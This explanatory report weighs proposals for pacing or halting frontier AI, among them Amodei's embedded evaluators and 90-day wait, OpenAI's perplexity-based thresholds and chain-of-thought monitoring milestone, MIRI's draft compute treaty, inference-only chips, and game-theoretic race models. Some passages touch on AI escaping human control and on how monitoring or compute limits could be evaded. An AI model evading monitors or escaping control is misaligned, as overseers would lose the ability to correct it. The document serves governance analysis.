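Amodei's plan of September 2026 starts with outside evaluators, because a promise to slow down means little if nobody can confirm it. Each frontier company would give a team of evaluators, for example from the nonprofit METR, the kind of access that employees have. They would see the company's offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and could publish their findings subject to limited confidentiality and security restrictions, as NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* explains. They would check that the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and examine training processes as well as finished models. Bank regulators already place supervisors inside banks in a similar way.

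In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Amodei suggests checkpoints, where a model that reaches a certain capability level would have to show specified safety properties before the company develops it further or deploys it. He also suggests limits on training compute and on the use of AI to improve AI, but he thinks companies could evade these more easily than tests of a model's behaviour.

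Antitrust law is an obstacle to a coordinated pause, because an agreement between competitors to hold back their products looks much like a cartel. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside frontier companies that working together will attract regulators' attention. An article in Lawfare argues that this problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. The article quotes Anthropic as expecting to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A company may therefore be willing to pause but afraid to make the agreement it would need first. Amodei wants governments to grant limited antitrust exemptions. A pause required by Congress would avoid the problem, because companies that obey the same law have not made a private agreement.

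But he wants companies to set voluntary standards without waiting for Congress, because passing laws takes time and AI is advancing quickly, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment on evaluators, but neither he nor Musk endorsed the full plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

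The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Amodei distinguishes four levels of agreement. Countries could start by banning especially dangerous uses, such as developing biological weapons, and then require safety assessments before a model's release. More ambitious agreements would limit AI's ability to improve itself and, at the highest level, restrict the overall pace of development. He considers the first two levels more achievable than a global slowdown. In the meantime, he wants the United States to keep its lead through tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. He also wants companies to protect their model weights better and action to be taken against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on answers from another developer's model.

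### A law with a waiting period

Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's sentient tree, who takes a full day to say hello. In his November essay, he nevertheless turns to Congress and proposes five principles for a federal law.

1. A company would assess the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, as Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports.
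2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models and could block training or deployment, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
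5. To cross certain capability thresholds, a developer would have to demonstrate improvements in safety.

The waiting period is the most concrete of these. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* quotes him as saying it would prevent self-improvement from "accelerating out of control". Research would not stop during the wait, because the company could continue using its previous model. The rule would instead slow a chain in which each model helps to build the next. However quickly the models worked, such a chain could produce at most about four new models a year with a 90-day wait, about six with a 60-day wait, and 26 with the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted on its own.

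Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wants the federal law to set minimum requirements that states can add to. He also wants companies that obey it to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both points but doubts that the first three principles have enough force. A company could write a risk report that satisfies the law but reveals little. He says Anthropic already has one safety framework written to comply with a California law, SB 53, and another for real use. The major companies already test their models, so requiring tests would change little unless someone acts on the results. He reports that embedded evaluators have not had quite the same access as employees, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property. If he is right, Congress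 could pass these parts of the law without slowing AI research much.

### OpenAI's capability thresholds

On 30 November 2026, a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could escape human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They propose limiting how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, and raising the limits as safety techniques improve and human capabilities grow. Developers would have to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

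OpenAI wants to define the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gives probability *pᵢ* to the token that actually comes next at position *i*, then over *N* tokens

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*

Perplexity is *e* raised to this power. A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures on 22 November in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. They come from a test on its internal code.

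| Log-perplexity | Perplexity (calculated) | Capabilities that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| About 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative capabilities, which he expects but cannot name |

Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. He sees this as a reason to track the score, since tests for known dangers may miss a new one. He proposes that developers agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The milestone might be a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI likewise wants the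 criteria for passing the first limit to focus on how well models can be monitored, because more capable models have become harder to monitor.

He acknowledges four problems with perplexity. Developers use different test data and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. The score does not correspond to any task people care about. It misses advances made after pretraining, notably step-by-step reasoning. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and small improvements will mean larger leaps in intelligence as models approach it. A limit that is slightly too loose could therefore do the most harm when models are most capable.

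The failure to register reasoning is probably the most serious of these. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they are almost three years apart. OpenAI made most of its progress in that period through reasoning and other training after pretraining. A limit based on perplexity alone would have allowed all of that progress, so OpenAI has good reason to plan on using other evaluations as well. The problem of comparing scores between companies looks more manageable. Microsoft has reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the score of the base model for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft could make this comparison because it divides text into the same tokens and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. Other companies would need a common test and a measure that does not depend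 on how they divide the text.

OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that Pachocki's proposal also leaves open how to measure the milestone and who would verify it. According to Diario TI, OpenAI relies on standards agreed between companies and gives governments no specific role, whereas Amodei wants a law. This is a little surprising, because OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that decisions about the pace of AI should go through democratic processes. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman called the limits "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. Nobody can estimate the probability that the measure goes into effect until OpenAI defines it.

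### Does rivalry defeat pacing too?

Amodei rejects a halt because rivals would continue, but they could also continue while American companies sat out a waiting period. A federal law could make all American companies wait, but it could also make all of them halt. Competition at home therefore gives no reason to prefer pacing to a halt, and any such reason must involve China.

Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, Freedom Bunker reports. If the lead is nine months and Chinese developers keep their present speed, the United States can delay its own progress by a total of nine months before China catches up. A complete halt would use up the lead in nine months, and 90-day waits that each delay the next American model by a full three months would use it up in three generations. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but even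 a twelve-month lead would allow only one year. In practice, each wait might delay progress by less than three months because developers would still have the older model's help, but it would then also give them less extra time for safety work.

The two measures still differ. A country can suspend a waiting period while it still has part of its lead, whereas an indefinite halt would eventually use up any lead. Pacing also preserves more of the benefits. But a three-month halt would use up no more of the lead than one 90-day wait, so the objection is strong against a long halt by one country and fairly weak against a short one.

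Amodei answers that export controls and better security can widen the American lead, which would allow a slower pace. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is already larger than Amodei suggests, and he doubts that China would push the frontier much further after catching up. A developer that is behind can copy methods that others have shown to work, but one at the front has to find its own. If Mowshowitz is right, the United States has time for a waiting period, but also for a longer pause than Amodei allows. This makes it hard to use the size of the lead to defend pacing without weakening the case against a temporary halt.

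A joint pace limit would also need trust and checks. It might be harder to verify than a ban on large training runs, because inspectors would have to know how a company uses a model internally. Amodei's preference for starting with agreements on dangerous uses and safety tests is a reasonable response, but those agreements would not slow research much. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that if AI poses a risk on the scale Amodei describes, governance cannot be limited to a democratic coalition. It suggests a United Nations process on verification, which would include China from the start but could easily take longer than Amodei thinks the world has.

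AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation, although the organisation's earlier plan put international coordination first. Starting at home would at least let the United States test its inspectors and limits before asking China to accept something similar.

*Pacing the Frontier* claims that the tools are missing, so it calls for a government-backed effort to develop them. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he would like companies to begin designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Ilya Sutskever, who heads Safe Superintelligence, warned that the effort works only if it is international and that a bad implementation could make things worse. If the effort succeeded, the tools would also make a joint halt more feasible, whether or not the signatories want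 one.

### Whether the rules would protect incumbents

Some critics suspect that Anthropic wants regulation because it would hold back competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, argues that when rules are written for companies with many lawyers, incumbents shape them and then shut others out, according to Freedom Bunker. Audits and evaluators are a heavier expense for a smaller company. But Amodei's proposals are for frontier companies, and a business that can pay for a frontier training run can presumably pay for auditors. Developers who publish their weights have a more serious complaint, because they cannot enforce a waiting period on others once people have downloaded the model.

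The waiting period would probably hurt the leading company most, since 60 to 90 days is a large part of a lead of a few months. One critic on social media therefore accused Anthropic of wanting its competitors to wait while it caught up. Whether the rule would help Anthropic depends on whether it is ahead when the rule takes effect, but whether the wait would make AI safer doesn't depend on the company's motives.

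Le Pogam also objects that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. The objection is fair, and it applies more strongly to a global halt, because some authority would have to decide who may train a model at all and when everyone else may start again.

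## The case that a global halt can be achieved

People who think a global halt is achievable mostly agree that neither Washington nor Beijing would order one today, and they see this unwillingness as the main obstacle. Frontier training needs enormous numbers of specialised chips, whose production a few suppliers control, and the US and Chinese governments have authority over most of the developers. The two governments could therefore probably get a halt if both wanted one. The chance that they try is low, but it could rise within months if their leaders came to fear for their own countries.

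Political will changed quickly in the summer of 2026. Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, which argues against a pause, describes how the danger to cybersecurity led President Trump to move from a hands-off approach to limiting the release of frontier models. Limiting releases does little to slow research, but few people would have predicted even this a year earlier. Willingness to pause can also weaken. Anthropic promised in 2023 to halt work that might be dangerous, but in early 2026 it said it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor. It said the policy environment now favoured competitiveness and growth over safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026).

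### The draft agreement

Scher and colleagues published their draft agreement in November 2025 so that leaders would have a text ready if they changed their minds. The United States and China would be the first members of its governing Executive Council, which would stay small because each extra member would make the rules harder to change. Other countries would join the coalition in return for security and access to AI infrastructure.

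The council could also change the two compute thresholds, which prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval above 10²². Scher and colleagues set them low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. To prevent evasion, nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, or their equivalent outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at a precision common in training, so 16 running at full speed would need about two years to reach the upper threshold:

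10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6 × 10⁷ seconds

They would reach the lower threshold in about a week. The rule would therefore make large secret runs very slow but would not prevent small ones.

Better algorithms would weaken these limits fairly quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after about 15 months a training run at the upper threshold could match DeepSeek-R1, which took four times as much compute. A single discovery can speed this up, as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did when it cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, as much as about two years of ordinary progress would. Researchers might also find an approach other than deep learning that needs far fewer chips.

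The agreement would therefore forbid research aimed at making general AI more capable, as well as research that would help people evade monitoring. Work on narrow systems such as self-driving cars could continue. Developers could train medium-sized models only with approved methods, so if inspectors found a new algorithm in one of these training runs, they would have evidence of forbidden research.

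This research ban is the hardest part of the plan to enforce. A large training run fills a data centre, but someone can work on an algorithm with a notebook and a small computer. Scher and colleagues argue that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills, so governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. This would probably slow research a great deal at first, but it would work less well over decades, because new people can learn from papers already in print and AI models may do more of the research themselves.

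Scher and colleagues admit that in mid-2025 neither government was concerned enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. They suggest introducing the agreement in stages, beginning with measures to build confidence and make AI projects more transparent. Arms control has usually developed this way. Governments could then act before they are willing to accept the whole agreement, but each stage would also give developers more time to advance.

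### An off switch before a decision to halt

Governments could also prepare for a halt before deciding whether to have one. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call the necessary technical, legal and institutional infrastructure an "off switch". It would include ways to monitor chips, the legal power to stop a project, and emergency plans for companies and governments. Barnett and Scher argue that even people who see no need for a halt should want humanity to be able to stop AI development.

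*Summary*, a shorter account by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains how a government might come to use the switch. A serious but survivable AI disaster, which MIRI calls a "warning shot", could persuade countries to agree to a short pause while they set up a longer moratorium. MIRI doesn't want countries to wait for such a disaster, since the first one might be too large to recover from.

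An off switch should be easier to achieve than a halt because more people would support it. In June 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI work, although the company had dropped its own unconditional promise. It also warned that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, calls the same idea "building the brakes" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* and thinks the case for it is quite strong.

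But an off switch would require some of the same concessions as a halt. To monitor each other's chips, the United States and China would probably have to admit foreign inspectors to their data centres, and a government that refuses a halt for fear of espionage would have the same reason to refuse inspectors. The option to halt could also disappear while governments are still deciding, and they might not realise until it was gone. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes several ways the option could be lost. Untracked chips could spread to more countries, and better methods of distributed training could let developers combine small groups of chips in different places. Companies could also automate AI research, or build a dangerous model that nobody could later prove had been deleted.

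Supporters of a halt disagree about when it should begin. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* advocates a temporary joint pause to give the industry time to prepare for safe development, according to Semafor. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes the plan as one in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Scher and colleagues want to stop before AI can automate AI research, which would probably mean stopping well before that level. They argue that once a model can do serious harm just by running, governments have to control inference as well as training, which requires much more intrusive monitoring.

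### Replacing the chips

The "hardwired" pause that Fithian, Holliday and their co-authors proposed in October 2026 relies on a physical limit. Training requires some operations that inference does not, and an inference-only chip would restrict them. A stricter design would build the weights of one approved model into the chip's circuits. Since training works by adjusting weights, such a chip could not train anything. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article by three of the co-authors, points out that such chips already exist. They have limited commercial appeal because new models replace old ones so quickly, but during a pause they would stay useful for years.

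As chipmakers produced more inference-only chips, governments would phase out the older chips that can train models. In the meantime they would have to find the older chips and check that nobody was training with them. Fithian told Nautilus that most would be easy to find, because businesses declare such expensive equipment to reduce their taxes.

The co-authors think governments could enforce the pause because the industry depends on so few suppliers. ASML is the only company that makes advanced lithography machines, and they are hard to smuggle because shipping one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Rare earths and high-purity quartz also come from only a few places. China can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs foreign components. Anyone violating the pause to go well beyond the current frontier would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or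 years, and would have to convince everyone else that the chips were being used for another purpose.

Scher and colleagues would leave existing chips in place under monitoring. They acknowledge in their draft that a country that abandoned the agreement could then start a large training run fairly quickly. If the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. The hardwired pause, which would replace the chips, would provide some of this protection while letting people continue to use AI.

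Inference-only chips may be difficult to get right. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates their feasibility as medium and estimates that they would take one to four years. It warns that people could probably use some existing inference chips for training without much effort, and cites a demonstration with Amazon's Inferentia. Designers would therefore have to make the new chips deliberately bad at training and expect determined attempts to get around the restrictions.

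Better algorithms are a larger threat to the ten-year pause. Suppose training GPT-6 Astra took 100,000 chips, and the compute needed for such a model kept falling by a factor of three each year. After ten years it would have fallen by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, and two chips could train an equivalent model in the same time. Even if the pause slowed progress to a factor of 1.5 a year, training would take only about 1,700 chips. According to the Mint article, a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. A ten-year pause therefore probably depends on something like the research ban in the MIRI draft, or on algorithmic progress slowing sharply when researchers can no longer test ideas on large models.

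Inference-only chips would also leave some room for existing models to improve, though the pause would still stop companies from training successors. Reasoning models do better on hard problems when they spend more computation on each answer, and the new chips would make this computation cheaper.

### Technologies that people held back

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2022) wrote that many people who feared extinction from AI dismissed the idea of slowing it as hopeless. She found this strange, since some of them had spent over a decade trying to design a superintelligence that would be perfectly good. She asked them to be equally ambitious about both projects. She thought the first guess should be that slowing down was "probably" right, though she did not claim to know.

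Grace offers many examples of valuable technologies that people developed slowly or hardly at all because of worries about safety or ethics. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries barely pursue genetically modifying humans, even though it could make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement about it. A scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison. Some technologies advance slowly even when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to make a drug from it until 1939. Grace guesses that economic forces are weaker than people commonly think.

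She also criticises the habit of treating every force as unlimited, as when people dismiss a regulation because it would miss some dangerous projects, or a delay because it can't last forever. A law that stops most projects for five years would still delay progress by nearly five years, unless the remaining projects are almost as fast.

Coordination also doesn't always require a world government. Grace observes that hardly anyone eats sand, because people understand that they would gain nothing from it. If everyone understood that an uncontrollable superintelligence would kill its makers too, nobody would have a reason to build one. But the people building frontier AI either expect to control it or think someone less careful would build it if they stopped.

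Nuclear weapons support Grace's case less clearly. The Washington Free Beacon objects that five recognised states had nuclear weapons when countries ratified the Nonproliferation Treaty, and four more have acquired them since. It credits American protection, more than the treaty, with persuading allies to do without them. Still, nine nuclear states after more than half a century is a fairly slow spread for such a powerful weapon. A spread that slow would be a success for a policy meant to delay AI, but a failure for a halt on superintelligence if the first country to break the halt could endanger everyone. Grace's examples, most of which are also delays, therefore make a stronger case for a slowdown than for a complete halt.

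### When fear favours a halt

Supporters of a halt expect leaders to choose it once they understand the danger. Carlsmith explains why this could be rational even for rivals. He thinks the AI race may be more like a stag hunt, in which rivals such as the two countries in the earlier example would both pause if each trusted the other enough. People often compare the race instead to a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is always the better choice.

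In Carlsmith's example, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country rushes and builds superintelligence first, and 60 percent if your rival does. If both go slowly, the chance falls to 10 percent, and the resulting world is somewhere between the ones you and your rival would shape. To compare the choices, this report adds values to his example: 1 for a world your country shapes, 0.75 for a shared outcome, 0.5 for a world your rival shapes, and 0 for extinction. The comparison also assumes that if both rush, each is equally likely to be first.

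| Your choice | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Go slowly | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
| Rush | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.35 |

A country does better by going slowly if its rival goes slowly (0.675 against 0.5), and by rushing if its rival rushes (0.35 against 0.2). The two countries could therefore settle into both going slowly or both rushing.

The result changes if leaders believe the danger is smaller. Suppose a leader thinks that rushing carries a 10 percent risk of extinction and that going slowly together carries none. With the same values, rushing while the rival goes slowly is worth 0.9 and going slowly together only 0.75. The leader would choose to go slowly only if the rival's world were worth more than 0.8. Scher and colleagues say that even a 10 percent chance of extinction should be enough to motivate a halt. It would be enough for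 leaders who think losing the race is far better than extinction, but perhaps not for those who see the rival's victory as a catastrophe.

Fear of AI and fear of a rival can push governments in opposite directions. Barnett and Scher describe a future in which the United States starts a national project to win the AI race, and they rate the risks of war, harmful lock-in and losing control of AI as high. A cyberattack that leaders blamed on another state would probably make such a project more likely, while an accident that clearly threatened every country would give governments a better reason to cooperate. Holliday told Nautilus that if AI attacks began to cripple critical infrastructure, policymakers might rapidly change their views of which options are reasonable, but he did not claim that they would choose a halt.

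Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic overall, but comparatively optimistic about regulation within one country. AI Futures Project suggests that the US government start with the simplest option, a temporary pause on improving the capabilities of frontier models, including those that companies use internally. International restraint is harder because no authority can impose it on the major powers. Carlsmith still thinks that a thorough international effort could succeed and that even limited or temporary success could make a significant difference. He disagrees with activists who want safety researchers to give up technical work and campaign almost exclusively for restraint, because someone has to use the time that a halt provides.

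### Who would control the halt

Carlsmith's main worries about international restraint are that it could concentrate power and that careless restraint could give an advantage to authoritarian governments. A complete shutdown would at least treat every developer alike. If a halt allows safety research on advanced models, someone has to decide who may do that research and when development can resume. These decisions would give a few officials and approved projects great influence over a technology that no one else could work on.

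Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse their plan, which would centralize control of chips and track researchers. They reply that the present course is more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, they argue, one to ten people might control it. The United States already inspects nuclear facilities and restricts publication of nuclear research, so many of the powers they want have precedents. They would limit these powers with narrow legal definitions, transparency and oversight by several countries.

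Their comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is coming soon and its owners will be able to control it. People who expect control of AI to stay spread among many competitors have more reason to worry about the halt itself. Even Barnett and Scher rate the risk of a bad lock-in as medium under their preferred plan, although they rate its other major risks as low. MIRI adds that the lock-in risk would be greater if one country gained a decisive advantage in AI before the halt, which is a reason to create shared controls early.

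The hardwired pause has a commercial version of this problem. If nobody could train new frontier models, the companies that own the existing ones would face no new competitors. The Mint article warns that these companies could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulate them. It also proposes internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work. The preserves would allow safety research, but would also contain the equipment that the pause was meant to eliminate elsewhere.

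### What happens when the halt ends

A halt could make later progress more sudden. Chips would keep improving while nobody trained larger models, so when the halt ended, companies could use years of accumulated computing power at once. People call this a compute overhang. *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 debate, explains that gradual progress lets developers find and fix problems in relatively simple systems, whereas a sudden jump could leave them with an AI much more powerful than anything they had seen.

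This objection is strongest against a short pause that stops training but not chip production, as the 2023 open letter requested. The hardwired pause would largely avoid it, because companies would have few training-capable chips when the pause ended and would need time to make more. The MIRI draft would leave a larger stock of chips, but it suggests that one condition for lifting the restrictions could be a globally monitored project that proceeds cautiously. Such a project could prevent a rush if the countries involved still accepted its authority.

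A pause can reduce total risk even if progress is faster afterwards. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that waits while its computing power grows and then partly catches up. In one scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the accumulated risk while the developer waits, but lowers the risk accumulated afterwards by 0.201. A later pause helps less because the developer keeps running a more dangerous model while it waits, and a pause that starts after about month 13 raises the total risk.

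These figures assume that the risk of each advance rises only in proportion to its speed. If advancing twice as fast is more than twice as dangerous, the catch-up could cancel the benefit. The compute overhang is therefore a good reason to stop early and to limit chip production during a halt, but a weaker argument against a halt that does both.

Some critics worry that the restrictions would never end. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that moratoriums on technologies tend either to end quickly or to become indefinite bans. Its examples of short ones include the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research and the 2014 moratorium on experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. It argues that an indefinite AI pause would be much worse than a brief one and probably harmful overall. If this pattern holds, the proposed ten-year pause would be unusual and could easily end early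 or become permanent. Scher and colleagues have less reason to object to a long ban because they already have decades in mind.

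## Does rivalry between the United States and China rule out a joint slowdown?

Rivalry rules out a joint slowdown only if at least one country would rather both race than both slow down, or if one could benefit from cheating before the other could respond. President Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met three times between May and November 2026 and set up regular talks on AI, but neither has publicly offered to slow AI development. They may be determined to win or they may not trust each other, and their behaviour would look much the same in either case.

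### Two games that fit the rivalry

Suppose the United States and China each either race or hold back. In this invented example, a country values the outcome at 4 if it races alone and wins, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 1 if it holds back while its rival races. If either country races, there is also some chance of a catastrophe that destroys both, which each values at 0. If leaders put that chance at 10 percent, every payoff falls by a tenth except the 3 for both holding back.

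| Your choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0.9 |
| Race | 3.6 | 1.8 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.8, although both would get 3 by holding back. Trust alone doesn't help, because even if the United States fully believed a Chinese promise to hold back, it would still expect to gain more by racing. An agreement with inspections could help if cheating by either side would quickly end the other's restraint. Each country would then be choosing between 3 for both and 1.8 for both, so it would accept the agreement. A country would refuse only if it preferred an open race to joint restraint, perhaps because it expected to win.

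Now suppose that leaders put the chance of catastrophe at 40 percent.

| Your choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0.6 |
| Race | 2.4 | 1.2 |

Each country now does best by doing what its rival does. This is an assurance game, like Carlsmith's stag hunt, and trust can be enough to produce restraint. With these values, the game becomes an assurance game at a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, where racing alone is worth exactly 3.

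Trust and fear can partly replace each other. If *p* is the chance of catastrophe and *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is the better choice when

*q* > (1 − *p*) ÷ (3 × *p*)

A leader who puts the danger at 30 percent must be 78 percent sure that the rival will also slow down. The required confidence falls to 50 percent if the leader puts the danger at 40 percent, and to 22 percent if the leader puts it at 60 percent. Better evidence of danger could therefore lead governments to slow down together even if they still distrust each other.

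Without inspections, though, a joint slowdown requires both governments to see the danger. If American leaders put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent and Chinese leaders put it at 40, the United States will race whatever China does. China will expect this and race too, although it would have preferred a joint slowdown. The catastrophe also has to threaten both countries, since a country that fears only its rival has a reason to go faster.

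The result depends just as much on how highly leaders value victory. If racing alone and winning were worth 10, the chance of catastrophe would have to exceed 70 percent before a country preferred to hold back along with its rival. Trump implied that the prize is very large when he said "whoever wins AI, wins."

Other assumptions could make restraint easier. If one racer creates a 40 percent chance of catastrophe but two create more than 70 percent, a country does better to hold back even while its rival races. A slowdown would also involve many decisions over several years, so even in a prisoner's dilemma each country could hold back for as long as the other did. A country that cheated would then gain a short lead but lose years of its rival's restraint. This works only if the rival notices the cheating before it decides the race.

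### What makes a race more dangerous

In their 2016 paper *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Chance determines each team's capability, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* measures enmity between teams. When *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

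When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's margin over the second team, Δ, limits how careful it can be:

*s* = Δ ÷ *e*

Here *s* is the leader's safety level, which cannot exceed 1. If the leader set *s* any higher, the second team would prefer to cut its own precautions and overtake. With a margin of 0.3 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Halving the enmity reduces it to 40 percent.

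The number of teams and what they know also matter. The following figures are for the model with full enmity and all capabilities between 0 and 1 equally likely.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 50% | 67% |
| Five | 80% | 83% |

When more teams compete, the leader usually has a smaller lead over the second team, and so less room to work on safety. A law that set a common pace for all American companies could therefore make the race safer even if China took no part, because it would make the race more like one between two teams.

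Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that, in their model, the danger increases when teams know where they stand in the race. A team that doesn't know any team's position, even its own, keeps some precautions in case it wins. Two teams that discover they are close will cut precautions to get ahead of each other. A team that discovers it has a long lead can add some, but close races are more common in the model than uneven ones.

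In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager drop the assumption that the team in front always wins and assume only that performing better makes victory more likely. They call a race decisive if a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning, and find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. The harmful effect of information depends on the assumption that a team can be certain of winning. Without that assumption, openness about capabilities can make a race safer.

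Whether the US and Chinese governments should tell each other more about their AI models may depend on how decisive they think a short lead would be. If they expect a lead of a few months to be decisive, learning that the rival is close could make both more reckless. Sharing information is more likely to help if they expect the advantage to be modest or temporary.

These models describe competitors who choose their precautions separately and cannot sign an agreement. They show which features of a race make it dangerous, but we cannot use them to predict whether two governments would agree to end one.

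### Whether racing serves the racer

In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to build artificial general intelligence is a mistake even for a country that cares only about itself. Artificial general intelligence is roughly AI that can do most of what people can do. They think racing would make catastrophes much more likely, including through nuclear instability, and would make safety research less effective. They also doubt that the winner could completely dominate the loser. In their view, cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, would provide most of the benefits at much lower risk.

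The doubt about domination greatly changes the games above. If the value of winning alone falls from 4 to 3.2, the chance of catastrophe at which restraint becomes attractive drops from 25 percent to about 6 percent. A 10 percent chance of catastrophe, which produced a prisoner's dilemma before, would then produce an assurance game.

Nuclear weapons are a good reason to doubt that building AGI first would give a country decisive power over its rival. China's missiles would still work the day after an American company built the first AGI. The strongest reply is that a sufficiently advanced AI might help its owner find and disable them. But a government that expected to lose its deterrent this way might attack first, so pursuing AGI would be more dangerous if it promised this advantage.

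Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less persuasive about what a country should do if its rival will race regardless. In both tables, the country's best response is still to race. Their argument gives each government a good reason to propose a joint slowdown, since proposing one has few downsides, but a much weaker reason to start slowing down alone.

### How close the race is

Epoch AI, a research institute, reported in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch combines results from many tests into one index, then counts how long a Chinese model takes to match a score that an American model has already reached. The average is near the lower end of Amodei's estimate of six to 12 months.

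With a gap this short, the United States would probably lose its lead if it alone halted for a long time. The index covers only models that people outside the companies can test. If American companies keep their best models to themselves for longer than Chinese companies do, the real gap is larger.

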